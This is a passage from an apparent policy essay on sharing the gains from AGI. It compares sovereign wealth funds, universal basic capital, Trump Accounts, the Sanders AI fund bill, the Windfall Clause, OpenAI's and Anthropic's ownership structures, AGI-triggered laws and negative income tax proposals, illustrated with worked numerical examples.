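| Sovereign wealth fund (SWF) | Dividends or public services | Managers whom the state appoints | Parliament spends the fund or diverts its returns |
| Universal basic capital (UBC) | Income from shares of their own | Each citizen | People sell their shares, or the state seizes them |
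| UBC with off switches | The same, plus the power to stop some machines | Each citizen | Owners build new machines without switches |

Under UBI, citizens influence companies only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate them, and a company can move abroad. A fund that owns shares receives its dividends wherever the company goes. UBC removes the state as middleman, so to cut off people's income, a hostile government would have to take property from millions of them instead of cancelling a payment.

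The ranking is not strict. Trammell and Ho note that a democratically run fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more say than they would have as millions of small shareholders acting separately. UBC also gives people less control if their accounts hold index funds, because the company that manages the fund normally casts the votes.

The off switches are meant to restore the power to strike. Each citizen would own particular machines and could shut them down, as workers today can withhold their labour. Trammell and Ho concede that the idea may sound "cartoonish" and that building destruction mechanisms into critical infrastructure could be very dangerous. Every new machine would also need a switch. If the stock of machines grew by 10% a year and only the original machines had switches, they would make up less than a tenth of the total after 25 years.

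### Capital or cash

The argument for paying people in cash is that their needs differ. Someone with $10,000 can buy shares, farmland or medical treatment, and a sick 75-year-old has little use for an asset that pays out over 40 years. Since anyone who wants capital can buy it with cash, it is not obvious why the state should choose for them. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why it might.

1. People might save too little or invest badly, because they grew up in a world where they could always earn a wage.
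2. Widespread ownership may protect everyone. A person who sells shares to a billionaire considers the price, but not the small increase in the billionaire's power over other people.
3. A large fund can do some things more cheaply. It can invest in private companies that are closed to small savers, and it can vote as a block.

Russia tried something close to UBC in 1992, when the government gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers for cash or put them into investment funds that later collapsed, and a few buyers ended up with much of the country's industry. Selling was often sensible, since inflation was destroying people's savings and they needed money for food. But each sale helped concentrate ownership, as we would expect from the second reason.

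A ban on selling would have prevented this, but shares that people can never sell or borrow against are worth little more to them than a UBI whose amount depends on company profits. If people can sell their shares immediately, the shares amount to a one-off cash grant. A compromise might let people sell only some of their shares, or sell them only after a certain age.

### Alaska and Norway

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from oil money since 1982. Its fund holds more than $89 billion and paid each resident $1,000 in 2025, according to a summary of Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). The fund holds about $120,000 per resident, so the dividend was less than 1% of its assets. Most of the money the state takes from the fund each year pays for public services.

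The dividend has been easier to cut than the fund. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal, but the legislature decides how to use the earnings. In 1999, 83% of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the earnings on government. In 2016, after a fall in oil prices had left the state short of money, the governor vetoed half of the dividend anyway, and the state's supreme court upheld his decision.

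Norway's fund is worth roughly $2 trillion and pays no dividend. It invests only abroad. The government aims to spend about 3% of the fund each year, the return it expects after inflation. That is nearly $11,000 per person, which people receive as hospitals, schools and pensions. Trammell and Ho therefore consider Norway's system closer to universal basic services, in which the state provides necessities free of charge.

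Norway's spending rule is a political agreement that a parliamentary majority could abandon. It has lasted since 2001, helped by broad cross-party support and the government's other sources of revenue. How the fund invests and votes its shares is more contentious. An article from the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, says the fund is widely regarded as the best-governed of its kind, but that disputes continue over which companies it should exclude and how it should vote. In November 2025 parliament suspended ethical exclusions while it reviewed the rules, partly because the fund might otherwise have had to sell its shares in large American technology companies.

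### Investment accounts for children

The United States has begun a small version of UBC. Under a 2025 law, the Treasury deposits $1,000 in an investment account, called a Trump Account, for each child born from 2025 to 2028. At 18 the child can use the money for education, a home or a business, according to Fortune (2025). The White House's *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America's Kids* (2025) explains that the accounts may hold only funds that track the American stock market, and that families and others can together add up to $5,000 a year.

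The scheme makes every eligible child an owner but could widen the wealth gap between them. If shares return 5% a year after inflation, the government's $1,000 grows to about $2,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday, enough to provide an income of about $120 a year. A child whose family adds the full $5,000 every year would have about $143,000, roughly 60 times as much.

Donors have tried to narrow the gap. Michael and Susan Dell pledged $6.25 billion, or $250 each for 25 million children. Gwynne Shotwell, the president of SpaceX, plans to give one share, worth $165 at the time, to each of more than 2 million children (Hoffman, 2026, *SpaceX No. 2 exec donates $320 million of stock to Trump Accounts*). Both gifts are very large by the standards of philanthropy, but at a 5% return neither would provide a child with $15 a year.

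Owning shares in only one company is also poor insurance. In May 2026, the *New York Times* reported that officials had discussed letting billionaires donate shares directly. Critics worried that one child might receive the next Nvidia and another the next Enron, according to Roll (2026), who studies such accounts at Washington University in St. Louis. A leading supporter of the scheme called the *Times* report misleading.

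Britain's Child Trust Funds suggest that personal ownership can protect capital if a later government stops funding them, but only for people who already have accounts. Children born between September 2002 and January 2011 received a fund, usually with £250 from the state. A new government then stopped the payments but left existing accounts with their owners. Hundreds of thousands of account holders have since reached adulthood without claiming their money, which supports the worry that people who own capital may not manage it well.

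### How large a fund would have to be

Pilot schemes for UBI usually pay no more than about $1,000 a month, according to The New Republic, which points out that this is too little to replace work. Suppose a fund paid that much to each of about 270 million American adults. The total would be $3.2 trillion a year, or 10% of a GDP of about $32 trillion. The size of the fund then follows from

fund ÷ GDP = (payments ÷ GDP) ÷ return

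At a 5% return, the fund would have to be twice GDP. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) reports that American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, and the third row of the table uses that figure.

| Yearly payment per adult | Total | Fund needed at 5% | Fund needed at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,300 | $0.35 trillion | $7 trillion (0.2 × GDP) | $12 trillion (0.4 × GDP) |
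| $12,000 | $3.2 trillion | $65 trillion (2 × GDP) | $108 trillion (3.4 × GDP) |
| $44,000, replacing all wages | $12 trillion | $240 trillion (7.5 × GDP) | $400 trillion (12.5 × GDP) |

American households' total wealth was about $180 trillion in late 2025, so no fund could replace wages today. Building even the $65 trillion fund from savings would take 47 years if the government put in 2% of GDP every year and the fund's assets grew three percentage points faster than the economy.

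AGI would make the task easier, because much more income would come from capital. On the island where wages fall, the owners of capital receive $1,200 million a year. A fund that owned a quarter of the capital could pay all 10,000 islanders $30,000 each, exactly replacing the wages they had lost. But the fund would first have to acquire that capital, and its price will already have risen if investors expect AGI.

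A fund can also fall behind the economy after it has reached the right size. Suppose it earns 8% a year, pays out 5% and reinvests the rest, while GDP grows by 10% a year. After 20 years, payments that began at 10% of GDP would buy 80% more but equal only 2.7% of GDP. This could happen if the fund owned ordinary listed shares while the fastest-growing AI companies remained private.

### The Sanders bill

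Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the largest of the current American proposals in June 2026. His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of AI companies, payable in shares. The tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics, and to new companies once they reached that size. Companies that also had other businesses would have to split those businesses off within 90 days.

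A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate members from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations, and distributing 5% of it a year could provide more than $1,000 for everyone in America.

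The arithmetic is right, but the companies pay far less than 5% in dividends. The Nation (2026) puts the likely cash at only tens of billions of dollars a year. If it were $50 billion, the fund would have to raise the other $300 billion by selling 4.3% of its shares each year. After 16 years, the public's stake would shrink from 50% to about 25%, even if share prices rose sharply. With half the votes, the commission could demand higher dividends instead, but the companies would then have less to invest.

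The fund could therefore pay people generously or keep control, but it would struggle to do both. The Nation argues that control is the better reason for the fund, because public officials could steer companies from the inside. In the LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, the legal scholars who designed the tax say they want it to provide both a public voice and ample revenue.

Making the companies bear any losses, which Sanders's office presents as an advantage, is a serious flaw for new companies. In the earlier example, where only one of ten start-ups succeeds, a fund that took half of the winner and shared none of the losses would leave investors with $6 billion of their $10 billion, so they would not have invested. The tax would do less harm to existing companies, which have already spent the money, unless their investors feared that Congress would impose it again.

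Control also has critics on the left. CEPR, a progressive think tank in Washington, calls an AI wealth fund "a seriously bad idea", partly because it would give President Trump's allies more power and partly because the debate promotes what CEPR sees as an AI bubble. The limit of four commissioners per party and the list from Congress would reduce the first danger, but a president whose party controlled Congress might still get a friendly majority. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress.

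### What AI companies have proposed

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund would invest in AI companies and in other firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory", and leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out where the money would come from.

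Altman has made a more specific proposal elsewhere, which Gardels quotes in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. Large companies would pay an annual tax of 2.5% of their market value by handing over shares. If the fund sold nothing, it would own 22% of each company after ten years and half after about 27. Its stake would eventually match Sanders's 50%, but investors would have time to adjust, and start-ups would be exempt while they were small.

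OpenAI has discussed a later, much more modest plan in which each large American AI company would contribute 5% of its shares to a fund modelled on Alaska's, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised by Quartz (2026). At the valuations Sanders uses, those shares would be worth about $700 billion. Paying out 5% of that each year would give each American around $100 a year. It was unclear whether other companies would agree, and the plan might need an act of Congress. Trump has said he is exploring ways to give the public a stake. The Financial Express' *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms* lists government seats on company boards, targeted taxes and shares in exchange for federal funding.

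### Plans outside the United States

Most other countries have no leading AI company whose shares they could tax. In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British Labour politician Byrne (2026) proposes a National AI Dividend Fund that would help build AI infrastructure and share the wealth it produced. Britain would then own part of the infrastructure on its territory. But data centres may earn much less than the companies that own the models and rent the data centres' computers.

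Governments with savings can buy shares. State funds from Singapore and Qatar have invested in Anthropic, and Norway's fund owns shares in most large listed technology companies. This requires no new law and no cooperation from Washington, but a government like Bangladesh's has little money to invest. Shares bought today would pay off only if AI companies did better than investors already expect.

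Switzerland has instead built a model with public money. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) argues that this is better than owning shares in private companies. It says the Swiss model, Apertus, performs far worse than the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but argues that it is much more transparent and can put competitive pressure on companies to behave responsibly. A public model would help people as users of AI, but would give them an income only if the state charged for it.

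### The Windfall Clause

Companies could also commit to sharing their gains without waiting for a law. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon and colleagues, proposes that AI developers sign a binding promise to give away part of any extremely large future profits. The amount owed would depend on profits relative to world output, so a company would owe almost nothing unless it became far larger than any today.

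Suppose a company promises 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and 20% of profits above that. World output is about $120 trillion.

| Yearly profit | Yearly payment | Per person worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0 | 0 |
| $1 trillion | $9 billion | About $1 |
| $3 trillion | $371 billion | About $45 |

A company that thinks it has a 1% chance of earning $3 trillion a year would expect to pay less than $4 billion a year on average, and might consider that a fair price for public goodwill now. Unlike most national proposals, the clause could also benefit people in countries that own no AI capital.

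Contract law would have to enforce a company's promise to pay out part of its profits, so someone, such as a foundation due to receive the money, needs the right to sue. The company could still keep its reported profit low by reinvesting everything or by moving its best business into a separate firm that never signed the contract. A promise based on shares is harder to escape this way, because shares gain value when a company reinvests successfully.

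### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began as a non-profit. In October 2025 it restructured and dropped its cap on investors' profits. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, a stake then worth some $130 billion. It also received a right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. It first committed to spend $25 billion on health and on protecting society from risks posed by AI.

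Unlike most shareholders, the foundation is overseen by the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states and negotiated conditions before allowing the restructuring. They can go to court if the foundation misuses its assets, but they cannot easily make it pay the public an income, because its charitable purpose gives it wide discretion over whom to help. At the time of the restructuring, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, which makes the foundation less likely to overrule the company.

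### Anthropic's trust, fund and pledges

Anthropic separates control from profit. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of others the company affects and a stated public purpose. Its purpose is to develop AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing.

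| Holder | Vote | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of seven directors | None |
| Company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | None from this special share |
| Ordinary shareholders, including the public and the founders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

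The trust has places for five trustees, who may not have a financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose new trustees themselves, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO*. So a majority of the board answers to people who don't profit from its decisions, but the public it is meant to benefit has no say in choosing them. The trust also has no money to distribute. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over the public benefit duty, and in a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth.

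Under this structure, a public fund that acquired half of Anthropic's ordinary shares would have only about a quarter of the general vote and could not elect any directors against the founders' wishes.

Money for the public would come from two other sources. The seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Each owns about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, the pledges were worth about $120 billion. The founders would keep their majority of the general vote after giving the shares away, which removes one reason to delay. Their special share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it.

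The other source is a Public Benefit Fund, which holds about 5% of Anthropic's shares. The board may add 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) lists donations to charities and "direct distributions to specific populations" as possible uses, including help for workers who lose out to AI. The fund was worth about $75 billion at the same closing price. If it paid out 5% of its value each year to all Americans, each would receive $11 a year.

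*Five Percent, If* (Token Runner, 2026) quotes an announcement that Anthropic expects roughly 20% of its shares to go to the public good, including shares that employees have pledged and the company has matched. This is a large share for a voluntary commitment, but the commitment is hard to enforce. A founder's pledge is legally binding only if it is a contract that a recipient or another party can enforce. Anthropic owns the fund outright and chose this form over a charity for flexibility, so the board decides who benefits and no outsider has an obvious right to payment.

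### Would the existing welfare state be enough?

Matt Bruenig, who founded the left-wing think tank People's Policy Project, argues in *AI could destroy the labor market* (2026) that AI's effects on the distribution of income do not require new solutions, because "well-established social democratic policy approaches will work perfectly fine". He accepts that AI's effects on things like education or friendship may require specific new solutions.

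Fewer than half of Americans have a job. The rest include children, students, pensioners, disabled people and carers, many of whom the state already supports. *UBI needs AGI to make sense*, from the right-leaning think tank AEI, points out that America already has an extensive welfare state, with public pensions, health insurance and help buying food. A government would not need to invent a way to pay people who had lost their jobs to AI.

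The rules on who qualifies for American unemployment benefits would need to change. Benefits usually last no more than 26 weeks, and recipients must look for work. These conditions make sense when jobs exist. Congress could remove them by amending existing laws, which supports Bruenig's point that the necessary reforms are familiar.

The larger obstacle is cost. The average American retirement benefit is about $2,000 a month. Paying that to every adult would take about 20% of GDP, while Social Security now costs about 5%. The extra 15% would raise American taxes from 25% of GDP to 40%, which is still less than Denmark, a democracy, already collects. But Denmark raises most of its revenue by taxing people's incomes and purchases, so it would also need a new source if wages disappeared.

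Bruenig's approach and public ownership are compatible. The Nation quotes him supporting public shareholdings, which he says allow "more fine-tuned control" of companies. A fund could help pay for an expanded welfare state, as Norway's does, and the state could keep paying benefits from taxes when the fund's shares fell.

Voters may resist both. In a March 2026 poll that Bruenig cites, 54% of Americans wanted the government to respond to AI-caused unemployment by creating well-paid jobs, and only 17% preferred direct income support.

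## When should the rules be set, and by whom?

Governments could create taxes, funds and benefits now to prepare for AGI, or wait until they can see how it affects jobs and pay. They could also pass laws now that take effect only once AGI has changed the economy. OpenAI and Microsoft tried something like this in a private contract and gave it up after less than seven years.

### A contract that depended on AGI

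When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft. AGI would stay with OpenAI, whose non-profit board had promised to use it for everyone's benefit. The contract therefore needed a test for when AGI had arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how that test changed.

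| Agreement | Test for AGI | Who decided | What AGI would have ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The definition in OpenAI's charter | OpenAI | Microsoft's rights to new technology |
| 2023, as reported | Ability to earn about $100 billion in total profits | OpenAI | The same |
| October 2025 | Not public | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel | Microsoft's exclusive rights, access to research methods and share of revenue |
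| April 2026 | None | Nobody | Nothing |

The charter's definition leaves open how to count economically valuable work and how far a system must outperform people. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone decided whether a system met the definition, although it stood to gain from the answer. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early (Fortune, 2025).

The profit test, which the news site The Information reported in December 2024, was easier to check. Its threshold was $100 billion, the most that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to receive. But profit is a poor measure of AGI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising. An AGI might never earn that much if competition from equally good systems pushed its price down to the cost of compute.

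An expert panel can be more impartial than either company, but experts disagree about what AGI is. The DeepMind Institute, which Google DeepMind launched in September 2026, defines it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). A system that did most office work but lacked some human ability could meet OpenAI's definition but not this one.

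By 2025, less of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft depended on whether AGI had arrived. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) published, Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 whether or not it had. In February 2026 the companies said the definition of AGI had not changed, but two months later they removed the definition from the deal. OpenAI now pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total. Microsoft described these payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

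Two companies with good lawyers and billions of dollars at stake eventually chose dates and sums of money over a definition of AGI. A tax law that took effect "when AGI is achieved" would probably work even worse, because every company that owed the tax would have a reason to dispute the date.

### OpenAI's profit cap

In 2019 OpenAI also limited what its investors could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, and later investors had a lower limit. Everything above the limit would go to the non-profit. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money as a kind of donation, since it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world".

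The *Economist* later reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. An investor who had put in $10 million could then have received $1 billion at first and $6.2 billion ten years later. In October 2025 OpenAI dropped the cap, while it was still making losses, and the non-profit received about 26% of the company instead.

In some cases, the exchange was not bad for the non-profit. Suppose the caps would have let investors keep a total of $1 trillion. The table leaves out the extra shares the non-profit may receive if the company's value rises more than tenfold.

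| Total the company pays its owners | Non-profit's part under the cap | Non-profit's part with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | 0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The non-profit does better under the new terms if OpenAI becomes an ordinary large company, and much worse if AGI produces the enormous profits the cap was meant for.

In 2019 investors gave up little by accepting OpenAI's cap on their returns, because hardly anyone expected returns high enough to reach it. The cap became expensive once large returns looked possible and OpenAI needed far more money from investors. The general public, which was supposed to benefit, had no contract it could enforce. State attorneys general bargained for the public but settled for other safeguards. Promises made before the money arrives, such as the Windfall Clause, are therefore easy to obtain but need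 an outsider with the power to enforce them.

### Laws that take effect when an indicator moves

Legislators could avoid defining AGI by writing laws that respond to its effects. US unemployment benefits already work this way. Since 1970, a programme has extended them in states with high unemployment, but its triggers can fire late and unevenly, according to Anthropic's economic policy framework (2026).

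The programme's basic trigger also shows how a rule designed for recessions can fail when job losses are permanent. A state qualifies if at least 5% of insured workers are claiming benefits and this rate is at least 20% higher than the average for the same period in the previous two years. If the rate jumped from 4% to 8% and stayed there, the extension would stop in the third year, because the average for the previous two years would also be 8%.

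*A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* (Mills, 2025), which is self-published, proposes a more ambitious version. Congress would pass a tax on companies' shares, to be triggered by an index of job disruption, before anyone knew whether the tax would be necessary.

The choice of indicator matters a great deal. Return to the island where 10,000 people work, and assume they all keep their jobs.

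| | Before AGI | AGI, wages rise | AGI, wages fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 60% | 30% | 20% |
| Average wage | $60,000 | $90,000 | $30,000 |
| Does unemployment above 10% trigger the law? | No | No | No |
| Does a labour share below 50% trigger it? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does an average wage below $60,000 trigger it? | No | No | Yes |

An unemployment trigger would not respond to the island's halved wages. This matters in practice because Imas expects AI to affect wages before employment. In Anthropic's extreme scenario for 2030, office workers could lose either their jobs or much of their pay, depending on how easily wages adjust. A law that responded only to unemployment would help only those who lost their jobs.

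A law triggered by a fall in the labour share would take effect even when workers are 50% better off. That would be a mistake if the law compensated workers for lost wages, but sensible if it changed what the government taxed, because wages would still be a shrinking part of the tax base. A good law would therefore use average labour income to start payments and the labour share to change taxes.

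The change in taxes need not be sudden. Take a country that taxes wages at 40% and income from capital at 20%. With a labour share of 60%, it collects 32% of national income. It could keep that figure constant by setting

tax rate on capital income = (0.32 − 0.4 × s) ÷ (1 − s)

where s is the labour share.

| Labour share | Tax rate on capital income |
|---|---|
| 60% | 20% |
| 50% | 24% |
| 40% | 27% |
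| 20% | 30% |
| 0% | 32% |

An error of half a percentage point in the labour share hardly changes anyone's tax under a sliding rate, but could switch a whole programme on or off under a single threshold. The formula assumes that the government can collect the higher rates without driving capital away.

### How triggers misfire

A labour-share trigger would need a sensible baseline. Employees' pay fell below 50% of American income in 2026, so a law with that threshold would already have taken effect, although AI cannot have caused most of the decline. The share also tends to rise early in a recession, because profits usually fall faster than wages. A payment triggered by a low share could therefore shrink just as people lost their jobs.

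Unemployment has the opposite weakness. It rises in every recession, so job losses from automation may be hard to distinguish from those caused by the recession itself. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90% of automation-related job losses happen in the first year of recessions. The difficulty doesn't matter much for unemployment benefits, since people who have lost their jobs need money whatever the cause, but it matters more for a new tax on investment, which could deepen an ordinary recession.

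Legislators might require high unemployment and strong growth together before a rule takes effect. A normal recession doesn't combine them, but a recovery can. In 1983, American unemployment averaged 9.6% while the economy grew by 4.6%. Unemployment then fell quickly, so a rule that waited three years before acting would have avoided this false alarm. But in Anthropic's extreme scenario, nearly all the damage happens within three years, so it is difficult to make a trigger both reliable and quick enough.

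People can also interfere with the numbers. Companies could pay founders in shares instead of salaries, or turn employees into contractors, which would change the measured labour share without changing anyone's work. Governments may pressure statisticians too. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after a weak jobs report. A figure that decided who paid hundreds of billions of dollars in tax would attract far more pressure.

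Even an accurate trigger works only if legislators let it take effect. In 1997 Congress adopted a formula that limited what Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, paid doctors. When the formula required cuts, Congress overrode it 17 times before repealing it in 2015. Social Security pensions have risen automatically with prices since 1975. Automatic rules seem to last longer when they benefit millions of voters than when they impose losses on a well-organised group, as a tax on AI companies would.

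### Committing early or waiting for evidence

One reason to commit to rules early is that many people don't yet know whether AGI will make them richer or poorer. Suppose a professional has an even chance of earning $40,000 or $200,000 after AGI. If each doubling of income matters equally to her, this gamble is worth as much to her as a guaranteed income of about $89,000. A rule that moves $50,000 from winners to losers would leave her with either $90,000 or $150,000, raising the gamble's value to her to about $116,000. She should vote for the rule today, but if she later learns she has won, it will only cost her $50,000.

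The argument is weaker for people who can already guess the result. The founders of Anthropic know they own a large stake in AI, and a call-centre worker in Manila can guess that she will probably lose out. But most voters in rich countries are still uncertain how they will fare, and workers who can strike have bargaining power that they may lose later. By the time the evidence is conclusive, the people who need the rules may no longer be able to get them passed.

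Legislation is also slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei says that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from a toy to something like a country of geniuses. The tax scholar David Gamage argues in Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) that governments that wait will be short of money when they most need to be flexible.

Early rules can be wrong, though. Amodei concedes that the right policies were hard to design before AI's effects had appeared. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them after ChatGPT's release. Anthropic's framework supports tax credits for companies that keep and retrain their staff, but warns that measures suited to a temporary shock could do harm in a longer disruption by tying income more closely to employment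 when that link needs to be loosened.

Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, gives a reason to worry less about waiting. If existing welfare programmes already contain the solutions, a government can expand them when people lose their jobs, without designing anything in advance. Countries did expand benefits within weeks in 2020, but many American states took months to pay the emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments because their computer systems were old. Replacing those systems takes much longer than passing a law to raise benefits.

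Such preparation is useful in almost any future. Dynan and colleagues argue that uncertainty makes policies that work across scenarios especially valuable. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) reports on 26 exercises in which participants responded to a simulated economic crisis caused by AI. It lists the capabilities and plans they thought governments would need beforehand. Such exercises are better at finding gaps in preparation than at showing which policies would work.

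It therefore makes sense to decide some things sooner than others. Governments can improve statistics and payment systems now, since neither improvement depends on a forecast. Tax rates can wait or follow a formula, because a later parliament can change them easily. Rules on voting rights, ownership, and control of AI-run police and soldiers are more urgent, because a mistake there could remove people's power to correct it.

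### Google DeepMind's assessment

*Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas, assesses 24 policies on work, welfare and tax under scenarios ranging from mild disruption to an economy with almost no human labour. Several AI agents carried out the evaluation, which a panel of economists might otherwise have done. In an essay with the same title, Jacobs and Imas (2026) discuss eleven policies and consider whether each would give people more control over their lives, protect their welfare, be feasible, and last across different scenarios.

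The paper recommends a phased "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy. Regret usually means how much worse a policy does in a given scenario than the best policy for that scenario would have done. A cautious government picks the policy whose largest regret across the scenarios is smallest. The scores below are invented to show the method.

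| Policy | Score if disruption is mild | Score if it is severe | Score if paid work nearly ends | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 10 | 20 | 0 | 90 |
| Negative income tax | 8 | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| Large universal basic income | −20 | 45 | 90 | 30 |

The negative income tax ranks first here, although it is the best policy in only one scenario. If the government ruled out the mild disruption scenario, the basic income's largest regret would fall to 5, and the basic income would rank first instead.

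Under a negative income tax, people with low earnings receive money from the tax office instead of paying it. With a guarantee of $15,000 and a withdrawal rate of 50%, the payment is

$15,000 − 0.5 × earnings

and it stops at earnings of $30,000. Here is what this would mean for 100 workers who used to earn $60,000 each.

| What happens to the 100 workers | Payment to each person who qualifies | Total cost |
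|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0 | 0 |
| 10 lose their jobs | $15,000 | $150,000 |
| 40 lose their jobs | $15,000 | $600,000 |
| All keep their jobs, but pay falls to $10,000 | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Nobody earns anything | $15,000 | $1,500,000 |

A negative income tax is a natural choice when nobody knows which scenario will occur. It responds to each person's income, so it needs no national trigger and works whether AI reduces employment or pay. If wages disappear, it becomes a basic income without a new law.

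One drawback is that people lose 50 cents of support for every extra dollar they earn. In four American experiments between 1968 and 1982, husbands reduced their work by the equivalent of about two full-time weeks a year and wives by about three. This reduction in work would matter less in an economy that no longer needed much human work.

The larger problem with a negative income tax is funding it. Paying $15,000 to every American adult would take about 13% of GDP, and in the case shown in the last row, nobody earns a wage that the government could tax to pay for it. A negative income tax is also as easy to cut as a UBI, and it gives people no ownership of AI.

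The ranking itself warrants caution. AI agents learn economics largely from economists' writing, so they may repeat ideas that economists already favour, such as the negative income tax, which economists have liked since Milton Friedman promoted it in 1962. Agents built on the same model could also share a bias. The ranking also depends on how the evaluation weighs income against control, which is a political choice. The DeepMind Institute describes its essays as conversation starters that don't represent Google's official view.

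### Anthropic's menu

Anthropic's first list, published in October 2025, sorted nine policy ideas by how severe the disruption might be, without endorsing them all. For nearly all scenarios, it included subsidies of $10,000 a year for employers who train workers. For moderate disruption, it included a programme for displaced workers that would initially cost about $700 million a year, or only $700 per person if a million people needed it. National wealth funds and value-added taxes were for the most disruptive scenarios. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, a commentary on the list, said the field still had no consensus and was almost entirely at the stage of generating ideas.

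The June 2026 framework goes further and ties measures to unemployment levels. The last column adds when the United States has reached each level without AGI.

| Unemployment | Main measures | When the country has been there |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for more people, wage insurance, training | Many ordinary years |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, payments for basic needs, rules to slow job losses | 1982, 2009 and 2020 |
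| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support and new taxes, with basic income and public funds as candidates | Never |

The top level is vague because it could refer to the peak in American unemployment in April 2020, which was 14.8% by the modern monthly measure, or to the peak in the Great Depression, which was about 25%. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, 17.9% of office workers are unemployed. If the rate for everyone else were 4%, overall unemployment would be about 13%, too low for the top level by either standard, even though office workers as a group had lost 31% of their income. Anthropic says governments should also watch wages, labour force participation and labour's share of income, but it doesn't say what levels of these should lead to action.

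The framework is more specific about slowing automation than the earlier list. At the middle level, Anthropic would support regulations that manage the pace of job losses, provided they applied to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to the others. Anthropic does not yet recommend particular policies for the top level. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which introduces the framework, commits $350 million to research and fellowships and acknowledges that advances in AI may make some of the proposals outdated before anyone can implement them.

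The two companies' approaches are more similar than they look. As unemployment benefits lengthen, Anthropic would move them towards the same minimum for everyone, which is roughly what a negative income tax guarantees. The main difference is that DeepMind's version could start now and expand automatically, while Anthropic's would need Congress or a trigger to move from one level to the next. Both companies would pay many of the taxes under discussion, so governments have good reason to do their own assessments.

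### What one country can do alone

A country can most easily tax things that can't leave, such as land and its own consumers. A value-added tax applies to an AI service sold in France, wherever the company and its computers are. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a token tax charged at the point of sale, which would apply in the same way.

Countries can also tax profits by where customers are. Gamage would treat a multinational and its subsidiaries as one company and divide its profit between countries according to sales. If an AI company earned $10 billion in profit worldwide and made 15% of its sales in France, France could tax $1.5 billion, even if the company reported all its profit in a tax haven. Many American states already divide companies' profits by sales. Countries have less freedom, because most tax treaties let them tax a foreign company's business profits only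 if it has a fixed place of business in their territory.

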